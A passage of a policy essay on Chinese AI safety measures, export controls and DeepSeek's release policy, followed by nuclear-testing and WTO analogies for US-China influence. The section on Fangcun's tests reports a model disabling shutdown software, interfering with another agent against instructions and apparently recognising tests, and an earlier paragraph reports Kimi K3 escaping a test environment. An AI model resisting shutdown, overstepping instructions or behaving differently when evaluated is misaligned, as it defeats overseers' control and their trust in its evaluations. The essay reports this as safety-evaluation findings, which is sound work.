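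Companies were slow to do anything similar. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke et al., 2025) compared more than 40 policy documents from the two countries. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, American laboratories defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. An October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, found published safety tests for 3.6 percent of 857 models (about 31) from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of the remaining models were presumably small or minor variants, so the survey of developers is the fairer measure.

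These figures count publications, so they miss the tests that some companies ran in private. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had run unannounced internal evaluations, which covered hacking and whether a model could copy itself. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attribute the secrecy of Chinese companies to Beijing's caution about the subject. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model that December, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing in the accompanying documents, and noted that outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or kept them secret. Secret tests can still lead a company to hold back a dangerous model, but safety advocates can't cite the results.

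### Less help for hackers

In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, before letting people download GLM-5.3, Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Ding and Anderson give no measurements of how much hacking ability the companies removed.

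American companies had been limiting dangerous cyber abilities for months by a different method. Anthropic kept the abilities of Mythos Preview intact and chose who could use it. A company that publishes a model's weights (the internal settings that determine how it responds) can't choose its users, so it has to weaken the model itself. Li Xiaojian, who runs the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, though no method removes the risk completely.

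Misuse of Chinese models gave the companies a reason to act. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. A June report by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had already cited a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. It didn't try to attack other companies' websites, but the researchers concluded that it lacked cybersecurity controls. The scaled-down K3.1 Pro came later, so the test may have influenced Moonshot, though no one at the company has said so.

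Government pressure explains better than misuse why several competitors reduced their models' offensive abilities within a few weeks of one another. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries had proposed an export ban on AI technology for generating malicious code. Misuse doesn't explain the timing well, because DeepSeek had the worst publicity of any Chinese developer, yet it is not among the companies that Ding and Anderson say had made such reductions by mid-November.

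The companies probably knew that the government was considering restrictions. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* discusses a Reuters report from the summer that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to consider limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. Z.ai's precautions in August came before the draft but probably after these meetings had begun.

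The American example may still have influenced how Chinese companies responded. Z.ai's warnings to organisations resemble Anthropic's decision in the spring to give defenders access to Mythos Preview. Staff who change companies also bring ideas with them. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, used to work for OpenAI. He said in Hong Kong in November that the hacking ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm." He could have learned this from OpenAI, from CrowdStrike or from his own tests.

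### What the export draft would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The October draft revision would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Regulators allowed a month for comments, but companies had to start registering such exports immediately, including those already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing wants the data to help decide what to license.

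The treatment of AI technology varies a good deal:

| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI-driven generation of malicious code; core technology of models trained on sensitive national data; agents designed for defence and critical infrastructure |
| Licence | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws; weights, source code and design of the most advanced models |
| Nearly automatic licence | Open-source release of AI technology; running a controlled model on the company's own cloud abroad |
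| No control | Technology already in the public domain; foreign use of a model through an app or a connection to Chinese servers |

A model counts as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or it ranks among the world's top ten. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the threshold for calculations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Only four had passed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. That group will grow, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

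The ministry gave safety as its first reason. A spokesperson quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026) said that non-state actors or malicious entities could misuse such technology against infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and that the controls would keep AI under human control. The ban on malicious code fits this explanation. It also gives companies a reason to remove hacking functions while continuing to publish their weights. A nearly automatic licence is of no use for a banned technology, and a developer can't be sure that officials won't treat a general model with strong hacking skills as banned.

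Most of the other terms look more like an attempt to protect valuable property. The top-ten test can include worldwide usage and training efficiency, which measure commercial success better than danger. The same announcement covers solar modules and gene therapy. In recent years the catalogue has mainly listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as rare earth processing. A government concerned mainly with misuse would probably have started with models that anyone can download, since they are the hardest to control, but their release would get a nearly automatic licence.

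Officials may not separate protecting a strategic asset from preventing harm. Huang and Li, in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*, reported in the summer that Beijing feared adversaries could turn shared Chinese technology into a weapon against China. The same rule can do both for someone with that fear. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that as Chinese models catch up in hacking, Beijing increasingly sees their abilities as "strategic assets". He was explaining tighter controls, and his explanation doesn't require any worry about loss of control of AI.

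The licences, which are now nearly automatic, could also become harder to get. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting open models flow for now but making clear that it can stop them. Xi Jinping has so far supported openness. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) quotes him urging his audience to "encourage open-source" at the Shanghai conference in July, the day after Kimi K3 came out. He also warned about the pace of AI in the same speech.

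The draft may have made companies less cautious for a short time. ChinaTalk notes that because the draft exempts technology that is already public, companies had a reason to rush out new models above the limits before the rule became final. A company that did so would have had less time for testing.

The limit of 10²⁶ calculations is the draft's clearest borrowing from American policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure, as does California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The Chinese ministry said it had consulted international practice. But an American export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, also used the figure, and the Chinese draft is an export rule too. Beijing may therefore have taken the figure from American efforts to compete with China rather than from American safety policy.

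In June, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most powerful models, though it later lifted the restriction, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su reads China's draft curbs on tech exports as a response to Western countries that demand sovereignty over important technologies.

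### Why Alibaba kept Qwen's weights

Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, so users could no longer download and customise the full version. This looks like a safety measure, and it makes misuse harder because the model runs on Alibaba's servers, where the company can watch for attacks and ban the attackers.

However, Alibaba had already kept its best model closed for the first time by April 2026, well before the export draft. DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to publish theirs, and Transpacifica concluded that Alibaba had made a business decision without government pressure. Keeping a model closed makes business sense because anyone can run a downloaded model without paying the company that trained it. The export draft also gave Alibaba no strong reason to keep a model closed, since it would make an open-source release one of the easiest exports to license. Commercial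 strategy is the best explanation for the closed Qwen model, unless Alibaba says it found a danger in this particular model.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has done more than any other Chinese company to say in advance when it would hold a model back. At the start of December 2026, it posted a summary of its systemic risk policy on its *Transparency* page. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news report of 3 December, describes three levels with different conditions for release.

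| Level | The model's ability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and explicit approval; before publishing the weights, tests without guardrails and consideration of a staged release |
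| L3 | At or above the world frontier | Analysis against red lines; no publication of the weights unless DeepSeek can show, and record internally, an adequate margin of safety |

The tests without guardrails address a problem specific to open models. When DeepSeek runs a model on its own servers, it can add filters that block a request for malware or a dangerous answer. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters, so a test of the filtered service could make a model look safe when the downloaded version would help an attacker. A stricter test would also retrain the model to stop refusing, as a determined attacker would.

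The condition for L3 requires DeepSeek to withhold the weights unless it can show that the remaining risk is comfortably below the red line. The record is internal, so outsiders will not be able to check how large a margin DeepSeek considered adequate. The condition also doesn't cover selling access to the same model, so a commercial company that already wants to keep its best model closed gives up little by following the rule.

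A more serious weakness is that the levels depend on what competitors have released. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on some test and the best model in the world scores 70. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is at L2 and needs the extra tests. If a competitor then publishes an open model that scores 66, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1 and needs none of them. It has become no safer in the meantime. (The scores are invented.)

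DeepSeek could answer that once a stronger model is publicly available, a weaker one adds little danger. This is reasonable if the competitor tested its model properly, but if it didn't, both companies may publish dangerous weights, and DeepSeek will have followed its own policy. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI avoids this problem because its red lines are based on the harm a model could do, regardless of what others have released.

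DeepSeek's models also usually trail the American frontier, so the company may rarely have to apply the L3 rule. But according to Actualno, the policy refers to models at or above the frontier in a particular risk area, so a DeepSeek model with outstanding hacking skills could reach L3 even if it lagged in everything else.

### The European explanation

European law may have influenced DeepSeek's policy more than anything done in Washington. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models lists four "systemic risks", the EU AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of such models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's list is nearly identical, whereas the thresholds that Zhang and colleagues describe in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies don't include manipulation. Developers who follow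 the European code also define risk levels by what a model can do, including at least one level that no existing model has reached.

DeepSeek had good reason to pay attention to the EU's AI rules. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* names it among the companies that European officials would monitor when enforcement began in August 2026, and reports that Brussels can fine offenders or cut off their access to the European market. On 29 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about the safety and security of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, though the Commission has not named them. Arab48 also reports that publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer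 from the rules on systemic risk. California's law gives DeepSeek less reason for concern, because its threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, which no released Chinese model appears to have reached.

DeepSeek seems to have written documents with such rules in mind before. Its card for the V4 model, released in April 2026, explains how to build the model into other systems and has entries for the hardware and software it needs. European law requires developers to give similar information to companies that build on their models.

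No source says that DeepSeek wrote its policy for European regulators, and the European rules don't explain all of it, since they don't require companies to keep the weights of frontier models private. The phrase "red line" also appears in the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which covers at least three of DeepSeek's four areas. DeepSeek may have taken the policy's structure from the European rules and some of its content from the Shanghai framework.

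If the European explanation is right, foreign conduct did make a Chinese company more cautious, but through a law that applied to it directly. Such a law works even if nobody in China believes that Europeans are sincere, and it doesn't require safety advocates to win an argument in Beijing. American sanctions might have a similar direct effect. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* mentions sanctions that Washington threatened against Chinese AI firms in the summer, but that threat drew a promise of retaliation.

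### Tests by a Chinese safety group

Five weeks before DeepSeek's policy appeared, Fangcun AI published an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 that tested whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. The model did better than earlier versions on blackmail and on access to dangerous tools. But it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent, and in 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

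The difference suggests that the model was trying to finish its task and obeyed a clear order to stop. An operator could reduce the problem with one sentence of instructions, though a safe system shouldn't depend on someone remembering to write it. In a longer task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

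Fangcun connects this work to the safety advocates. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026), two Tsinghua institutes, including Andrew Yao's College of AI, helped start it in January 2026. Fangcun said it took no money, free computing power or special access from any developer. It does have a commercial interest in safety because it develops safety products.

Global Times then published a friendly interview with Li and his chief scientist, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Li argued for independent evaluation and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic work with outside testers. A Chinese advocate was using American practice to support his case in state media, much as we would expect if American signals strengthen safety advocates in China. But the interview was in English, so it shows less about how he argues with Chinese officials or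 developers.

### What would show the advocates' influence

Nobody has shown that safety advocates caused any of these steps. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a sentence in DeepSeek's policy, quoted by Actualno, saying that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement in frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. Chinese advocates are among those experts and take part in that discussion, but so do their American, British and European colleagues, and a company can read published research without anyone persuading it. Actualno calls the policy a direct consequence of growing Chinese concern and of TC260's third safety framework, but cites no document or interview to support this.

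Better evidence of advocates' influence would come from inside a company. A DeepSeek employee could say who proposed the policy and who opposed it, or a draft could show that researchers proposed the rule on weights before the commerce ministry raised the subject. Advocates of testing would also have gained a say in what DeepSeek does if it adopted Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations for its red lines or gave Fangcun access to a model before release. Showing that an American signal helped advocates would take separate evidence, such as a memo in which a DeepSeek researcher cited Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview to win the argument.

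The most persuasive evidence that safety concerns had made a Chinese company more cautious would be a release that it cancelled at its own expense after the model failed a test designed by safety researchers. Regulators would need to have been willing to allow the release, and the company to have had no commercial reason to keep the model closed. Alibaba had a commercial reason for its decision on Qwen, and DeepSeek has not yet announced that it has withheld any model under its new policy.

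## Three earlier cases in which foreign conduct affected a domestic balance

Older disputes offer better evidence of how foreign conduct affects an argument inside a government, because participants have since described what happened. In three disputes that resemble the one over AI, Soviet scientists wanted to stop nuclear tests, Chinese diplomats wanted to sign a treaty banning them, and a Chinese premier wanted his country to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). All of them got at least part of what they wanted, so these cases can show how foreign conduct helps or hurts such advocates, but not how often they fail.

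### Soviet scientists and the test moratorium

In the early 1980s, Soviet experts disagreed about whether to build space-based weapons that could shoot down missiles. One missile industry leader wanted to put interceptors in orbit. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had developed high-powered lasers, helped the leadership review such proposals, and the reviewers found serious weaknesses. The question became urgent in March 1983, when President Reagan announced a similar American programme, soon nicknamed Star Wars. Velikhov organised a committee of Soviet scientists to study the problem and talk to American colleagues. His deputy, Roald Sagdeev, led studies that recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy. This account comes from *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). All three took part in the events, so they have some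 interest in making scientists look important.

The committee asked American scientists in an open letter whether they still opposed missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it did, and the two groups began to visit each other. Velikhov also spoke at a US Senate forum on nuclear winter and criticised space weapons in the Washington Post, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Frank von Hippel, the federation's chairman, had never heard of Mikhail Gorbachev then and wasn't sure how much the committee's members mattered in Moscow. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know," he recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021).

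In December 1984, the Party's Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took power three months later. Gorbachev's first step in nuclear arms control was to stop Soviet underground tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He had planned to stop only until the end of the year, but he extended the moratorium through 1986 even though Reagan refused to join it.

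The Reagan administration gave two main reasons for refusing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arguments Against a Test Ban Fizzle* in August 1986: nobody could verify a ban, and the United States needed tests to be sure its weapons worked. At an event recorded in the Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons*, Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official, called proposals for a moratorium an old theme of Soviet propaganda. According to Time, Reagan was not eager for a total ban even if the two sides could agree on verification, although 46 senators had urged him to resume talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Ban--How Big a Loss?* said that the verification argument was partly a cover for this lack of interest, but that verification was also a real problem. Gorbachev had offered to accept inspections "where necessary", which left Moscow to decide when they were necessary.

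Velikhov and the Americans tried to solve the verification problem without waiting for Washington. In May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that Soviet and American scientists jointly run seismic stations around the nuclear test sites in both countries. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend. On 9 July, American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk site.

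Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use, because small explosions stand out better at those frequencies. A Norwegian seismic array had demonstrated this in 1979, when its record showed a distant earthquake at lower frequencies and a sharp spike from a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan at higher ones. The team placed its permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and used chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried the signal.

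The stations had their clearest political effect in the United States. In August 1986, the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have stopped American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the Soviet display of openness for the vote. A rival government had stopped its own tests and let foreigners check, and this strengthened the Americans who already wanted a ban. It didn't persuade Reagan, and supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate. By the time President Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992, the Soviet Union had collapsed, which probably helped the measure pass much more than the stations did.

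### Did scientists or pressure restrain Moscow?

Historians disagree about what produced Soviet restraint. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista argues that international networks of scientists and physicians influenced Soviet policy from Khrushchev's time to Gorbachev's. In a favourable review, Abrams (2001) attributes the moratorium at least partly to people such as Velikhov and the foreigners they talked to, and says it didn't come from creative thinking in the defence and foreign ministries.

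The opposing view is that Reagan's military spending and missile defence plan threatened the Soviet Union with bankruptcy and forced Gorbachev to retreat. Abrams calls this "conservative mythology", so his account of it is probably not the most generous one. The argument has force, because a Soviet leader who could easily afford an arms race would have had less reason to listen to Velikhov. But it doesn't explain why Gorbachev began by stopping nuclear tests, which presumably saved little money and gave the United States a chance to get ahead.

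Both explanations could be partly true. Reagan's programme created a problem for Soviet leaders, and the scientists offered them a cheaper answer than copying it. Velikhov founded his committee in response to Reagan's announcement, so a hostile American act gave Soviet advocates of restraint an opportunity. The same act helped their opponents, since an official who wanted interceptors in orbit could now cite an American plan to build them. Which side gained more depended on who was advising the leader.

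The Soviet Union's centralised politics made such advice unusually powerful. In an earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista found that foreign and domestic campaigners for disarmament had considerable success in the 1980s on nuclear testing and missile defence. As the system opened up after 1989, they could promote their ideas more freely but were less able to get them carried out. In 1985 Gorbachev could overrule the ministries, so a scientist might need to persuade only him. Power in China is also concentrated at the top, so a Chinese advocate might achieve a great deal by gaining the trust of one top leader, and very little otherwise.

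### China signs the test ban treaty

The 1992 American law also required the government to start negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. When the talks opened in January 1994, China had to decide whether to give up tests that its weapons scientists said they still needed. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), reconstructed the debate partly from interviews with Chinese officials.

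The armed forces and the nuclear weapons laboratories didn't oppose the treaty in principle, but said that China was "not technically ready" to sign. The United States had carried out far more tests and was spending heavily to keep its weapons reliable without new ones. Chinese scientists feared that if the United States also built effective missile defences, China might no longer be able to retaliate after an attack. The foreign ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake. It also argued that a ban would encourage American and Russian disarmament and create peaceful conditions for economic growth.

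Foreign pressure strengthened the foreign ministry's case by leaving China isolated. Russia, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing by the end of 1992. France resumed testing for a final series of six, but after it finished in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had already frozen its grant aid in protest, and three Central Asian neighbours complained about the environmental damage. After decades of speeches in favour of disarmament, China had to oppose a United Nations resolution calling for a halt. When it announced a moratorium in July 1996, the government said it was partly responding to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

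The foreign ministry won, but the weapons scientists got much of what they needed first. China carried out six tests in 25 months, more than twice its usual rate, including some in summer months when it had never tested before. The laboratories gained time because China's negotiators held out for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and objected to parts of the inspection system. The negotiators dropped their main objections soon after Beijing announced that it would test only once more. Later American and Chinese disclosures suggest that China's warhead designs were further along than Western analysts had thought.

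Gill and Medeiros think that the leadership may have decided in principle to sign by 1993, before the talks began. If so, foreign pressure did less to change its mind than to make delay embarrassing. That still mattered, because a government that intends to stop testing eventually can keep finding reasons to test again.

### Learning and adaptation

Foreign contacts also helped create a group of Chinese arms control specialists. American and Chinese officials had discussed the subject since the early 1980s, according to *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros, 2001). Gill and Medeiros found that by the late 1990s, like-minded experts in different parts of the Chinese government were more willing to take advice from outsiders, including foreigners. Zou Yunhua, a serving officer who later joined the delegation to the test ban talks, had written in 1994 that a ban was inevitable. Sun Xiangli,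 a physicist in the weapons laboratories, wrote a study of what the ban meant for China that Stanford University published in 1997.

But much of this expertise appeared too late to explain the decision. The foreign ministry set up its arms control department in the autumn of 1997, a year after China signed, and Sun's study also came out that year. Gill and Medeiros say that the growing number of negotiations created a demand for specialists. The treaty may therefore have contributed more to the growth of the expert community than that community contributed to China's decision to sign.

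Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist who studies Chinese security policy, drew a useful distinction in the title of his 1996 article "Learning versus adaptation". A government learns if it comes to believe something new, for example that limiting its own weapons can make it safer. It adapts if it keeps its old aims but finds that signing a treaty is now the best way to pursue them.

The test ban looks more like adaptation, at least among the top leaders. Gill and Medeiros found that the reasons given for the decision were about China's national interests, with little sign of a new belief in cooperative security. This doesn't settle what the diplomats believed, since a diplomat whose beliefs had changed would still use national interest to persuade generals. Some specialists probably did change their minds about arms control, while their leaders only reassessed what served China's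 interests.

Adaptation can still last. Von Hippel and colleagues say that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with the test ban since 1998, although it never formally entered into force and the United States has not ratified it. The Trump administrations have accused China of small secret tests, but von Hippel and colleagues consider the seismic evidence ambiguous. A promise to stop testing doesn't limit the number of warheads, however, and China has been building more in recent years. Johnston's related article, *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, lists four influences on how far such a build-up goes: American decisions about weapons and arms control, Chinese military doctrine, China's resources and its commitment to arms control.

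Foreign approval can also help specialists ask for more. In August 1995, an Asian security forum encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policy. Three months later, China published 34 pages on arms control that contained almost nothing new. Foreign governments welcomed the paper more warmly than many Chinese officials had expected, and Chinese diplomats began calling for a fuller one. Military officers led the drafting of the 1998 version, which covered defence policy as a whole but still revealed little. CnAISDA, which began without staff or a budget, resembles that first paper. Foreign interest might help its founders ask for both, or it might convince officials that a website and some meetings are enough.

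American pressure on China's arms sales to Iran produced agreements that were easier to evade than the test ban. Washington offered nuclear cooperation and better relations, and China agreed to drop the sale of two power reactors and a uranium plant. Chinese officials later described the reactor deal as "suspended", while the Americans said it had ended. China also promised to respect international limits on missile exports, but it went on helping Iran with a model whose 180-kilometre range was too short for the limits to apply. Some Chinese companies opposed a ban on cruise missile sales to Iran that cost them a good deal of revenue. No similar group of exporters opposed the test ban.

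### Zhu Rongji's failed visit to Washington

When Premier Zhu Rongji flew to the United States in April 1999, China had been trying to join the world trade system for 13 years. Protected industries and their ministries resisted the necessary concessions, and until 1998 they had a powerful ally in Zhu's predecessor, Li Peng. Zhu had been lukewarm at first but came to favour membership because foreign competition would force state-owned companies to reform. President Jiang Zemin also supported it.

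American encouragement helped them. According to Fewsmith's *China and the WTO* (1999), President Clinton wrote to Jiang three times between November 1998 and February 1999 to say he hoped for a quick agreement. Later in February, an enlarged Politburo meeting apparently approved broad concessions. Fewsmith thinks the letters provided the final push, but China had other reasons too, including a slowing economy and the fear that Taiwan might join the WTO first. His account of what happened inside the leadership relies on anonymous interviews with Chinese observers, so parts may be gossip.

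Clinton then refused the offer he had asked for. His foreign policy advisers wanted to accept it, but he sided with his domestic advisers, who warned that Congress would reject a deal without more protection for American unions and industries. On the morning of 7 April he said it would be wrong to walk away from a good agreement with China, and that evening he turned the offer down. In remarks that Time printed, Zhu blamed the "political atmosphere" rather than any large gap between the two sides. Charlene Barshefsky, the chief American negotiator, agreed that the two sides had been extremely close. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Zhu Criticizes Clinton Over Failed Trade Bid*, she defended the delay and denied that Clinton had overruled her.

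Her office made matters worse by posting a 17-page list of China's concessions on its website. The Americans may have wanted to win business support or stop China from backing out of the concessions. The list gave every threatened ministry details to attack, and the minister in charge of telecommunications reportedly offered to resign. Zhu had publicly given up a great deal and come home with almost nothing. Critics online called him a traitor and compared his concessions to the demands Japan made in 1915, when it tried to turn China into a colony.

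On 8 May, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Serbia. Washington called it an accident, but many Chinese officials didn't believe it. Li Peng reportedly used the anger to attack Zhu at a Politburo meeting. He accused Zhu of ignoring Jiang's authority, speaking carelessly in America and pushing too many reforms too fast. Li didn't say joining the WTO was wrong, which would have meant criticising Jiang. Jiang reportedly agreed with Li, and by June Zhu had lost responsibility for reforming state-owned companies.

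Clinton regretted his decision within days and spent the following months trying to repair relations. He telephoned Jiang in October and November, then sent Barshefsky and another senior adviser to Beijing. After six days of negotiations, the two governments signed an agreement on 15 November that seemed roughly as strong as the April offer. Clinton had gained little from the delay, and the Chinese official who had done most to meet his demands had suffered for it.

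Not everyone thought the April visit had damaged Zhu. In *Zhu Rongji, Political Magician*, Duesterberg called it a triumph that turned American criticism against Clinton, but he was judging the reaction in the United States, where business leaders were furious that Clinton had let the deal go. Soon after the visit, O'Neill reported in the *South China Morning Post* that people in Beijing generally still expected a deal before November. This suggests that Zhu could have survived the refusal if the bombing hadn't followed.

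The bombing can't explain all the damage, because Zhu's side was already on the defensive. On 6 May, two days before the bombing, the trade minister publicly claimed that the American list of concessions was inaccurate. The Heritage Foundation's *Information Ministry Chief's Resignation is a Letter to Bill Clinton*, a commentary from the same month, blamed Clinton's tactics for undermining Zhu's reputation at home. The refusal and the list gave Zhu's enemies a case against him, and the bombing made him much harder to defend.

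### Patrons, costs and checks

The cases differ in ways that help explain why foreign conduct strengthened some advocates and hurt others.

| Case | Patron at the top | Cost of the foreign act | Could outsiders check compliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test moratorium | Gorbachev, from March 1985 | Low: American scientists gave time and equipment, and Washington gave nothing | Yes, with seismic stations | Soviet tests stopped for more than a year |
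| Chinese signature of the test ban | Leaders who had probably accepted a ban in principle | High: the other nuclear powers gave up testing | Mostly, with seismic stations and inspections | China signed after finishing its tests |
| WTO entry | Jiang Zemin | Low for the letters; accepting the offer would have meant a fight with Congress | Yes, from published tariffs and ownership limits | Zhu lost power, but China got its agreement |

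In every case, the advocates had support at the top by the time foreign conduct helped them. Earlier contacts can still be useful. In 1984, the meetings between Soviet and American scientists had no apparent effect on policy, but they became valuable when Gorbachev took power, because Velikhov already knew whom to call. It might therefore be sensible for an American who wants to help Chinese safety advocates to keep up contacts for years without results.

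A patron is also more likely to protect a policy than to protect the person advocating it. Jiang continued the WTO bid but let Zhu take the blame for it. The People's Daily compared the United States to Nazi Germany in an article that Fewsmith thinks Jiang approved to satisfy his critics. If an American government embarrassed the Chinese leadership over AI, Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi could lose influence even as China continued the safety measures they had recommended.

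Gorbachev stopped a military programme that his rival was continuing, and Jiang backed concessions that powerful ministries opposed. Xi Jinping has adopted the safety advocates' language about human control, but he hasn't visibly supported them in a dispute where Chinese developers would have to give up something comparable.

How much a foreign government sacrifices explains less about its influence than one might expect. Clinton gave up little by writing his letters, yet they seem to have helped sway the Politburo, probably because they offered something China wanted. He could also easily back out, and when he did, he left Zhu politically exposed. Gorbachev's moratorium required a large sacrifice, but it mostly convinced Americans who already favoured a ban. Those Americans could win a vote in the House of Representatives without the president. Chinese safety advocates have no comparable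 institution to work through, so even an American slowdown that required a large sacrifice might encourage them without persuading the leadership.

Verification did more to sustain restraint in nuclear testing than to start it. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests almost a year before the first American seismologist reached Kazakhstan. American supporters of a test ban could then point to the seismic stations there when opponents claimed that nobody could verify a ban.

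### Where AI differs

Instruments in Norway can detect an underground nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan. Training an AI model leaves no such trace outside the data centre. Foreign evaluators inside a laboratory could learn more, but they might also see how the company builds its models. The Soviet government could let the seismologists into Kazakhstan without showing them a warhead, because they only needed to measure vibrations in the rock.

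China could also stop testing once it had warheads it trusted. A reliable warhead remains useful for years, even if another country builds a better one, because it can still destroy a city. A leading AI model, however, may look outdated within months. As long as China trails the United States, and perhaps afterward, its development-first camp could therefore use the weapons scientists' argument that the country is "not technically ready."

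Commercial interests make the AI case more like missile exports than nuclear tests. Chinese companies lost no customers when the country stopped nuclear testing, but a rule that delays an AI model can reduce its developer's revenue and market share. WTO entry also threatened some Chinese companies, but it promised others lower import costs and new markets, which gave Zhu some allies. Strict testing of AI models benefits few companies other than those that sell safety services.

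International pressure on China over AI is weaker too. In 1996 China was the last country still testing nuclear weapons, and both rich and poor governments wanted it to stop. As long as President Trump opposes global rules on AI, Chinese officials who want to move fast don't have to worry about China standing alone, so diplomats who want more caution can't use the argument that won the debate over the test ban.

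Finally, the nuclear advocates had more time. The test ban treaty was signed thirteen years after the first exchanges between Velikhov's committee and the American scientists. An advocate who believes that AI is already speeding up its own improvement can't count on having a decade to build contacts and wait for a sympathetic leader.

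## The case for and against safety as a point of US-China cooperation

American and Chinese leaders have agreed several times since 2023 to talk about AI, but neither government has promised anything that would change how its companies build, test or release a model. The table lists the main steps. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV covered most of them in an October 2026 programme.

| Meeting | What the two governments agreed | What it obliges them to do |
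|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing new: officials discussed the risks of AI and its global governance | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and militaries should develop AI responsibly | Keep AI out of control of nuclear weapons, with no inspections |
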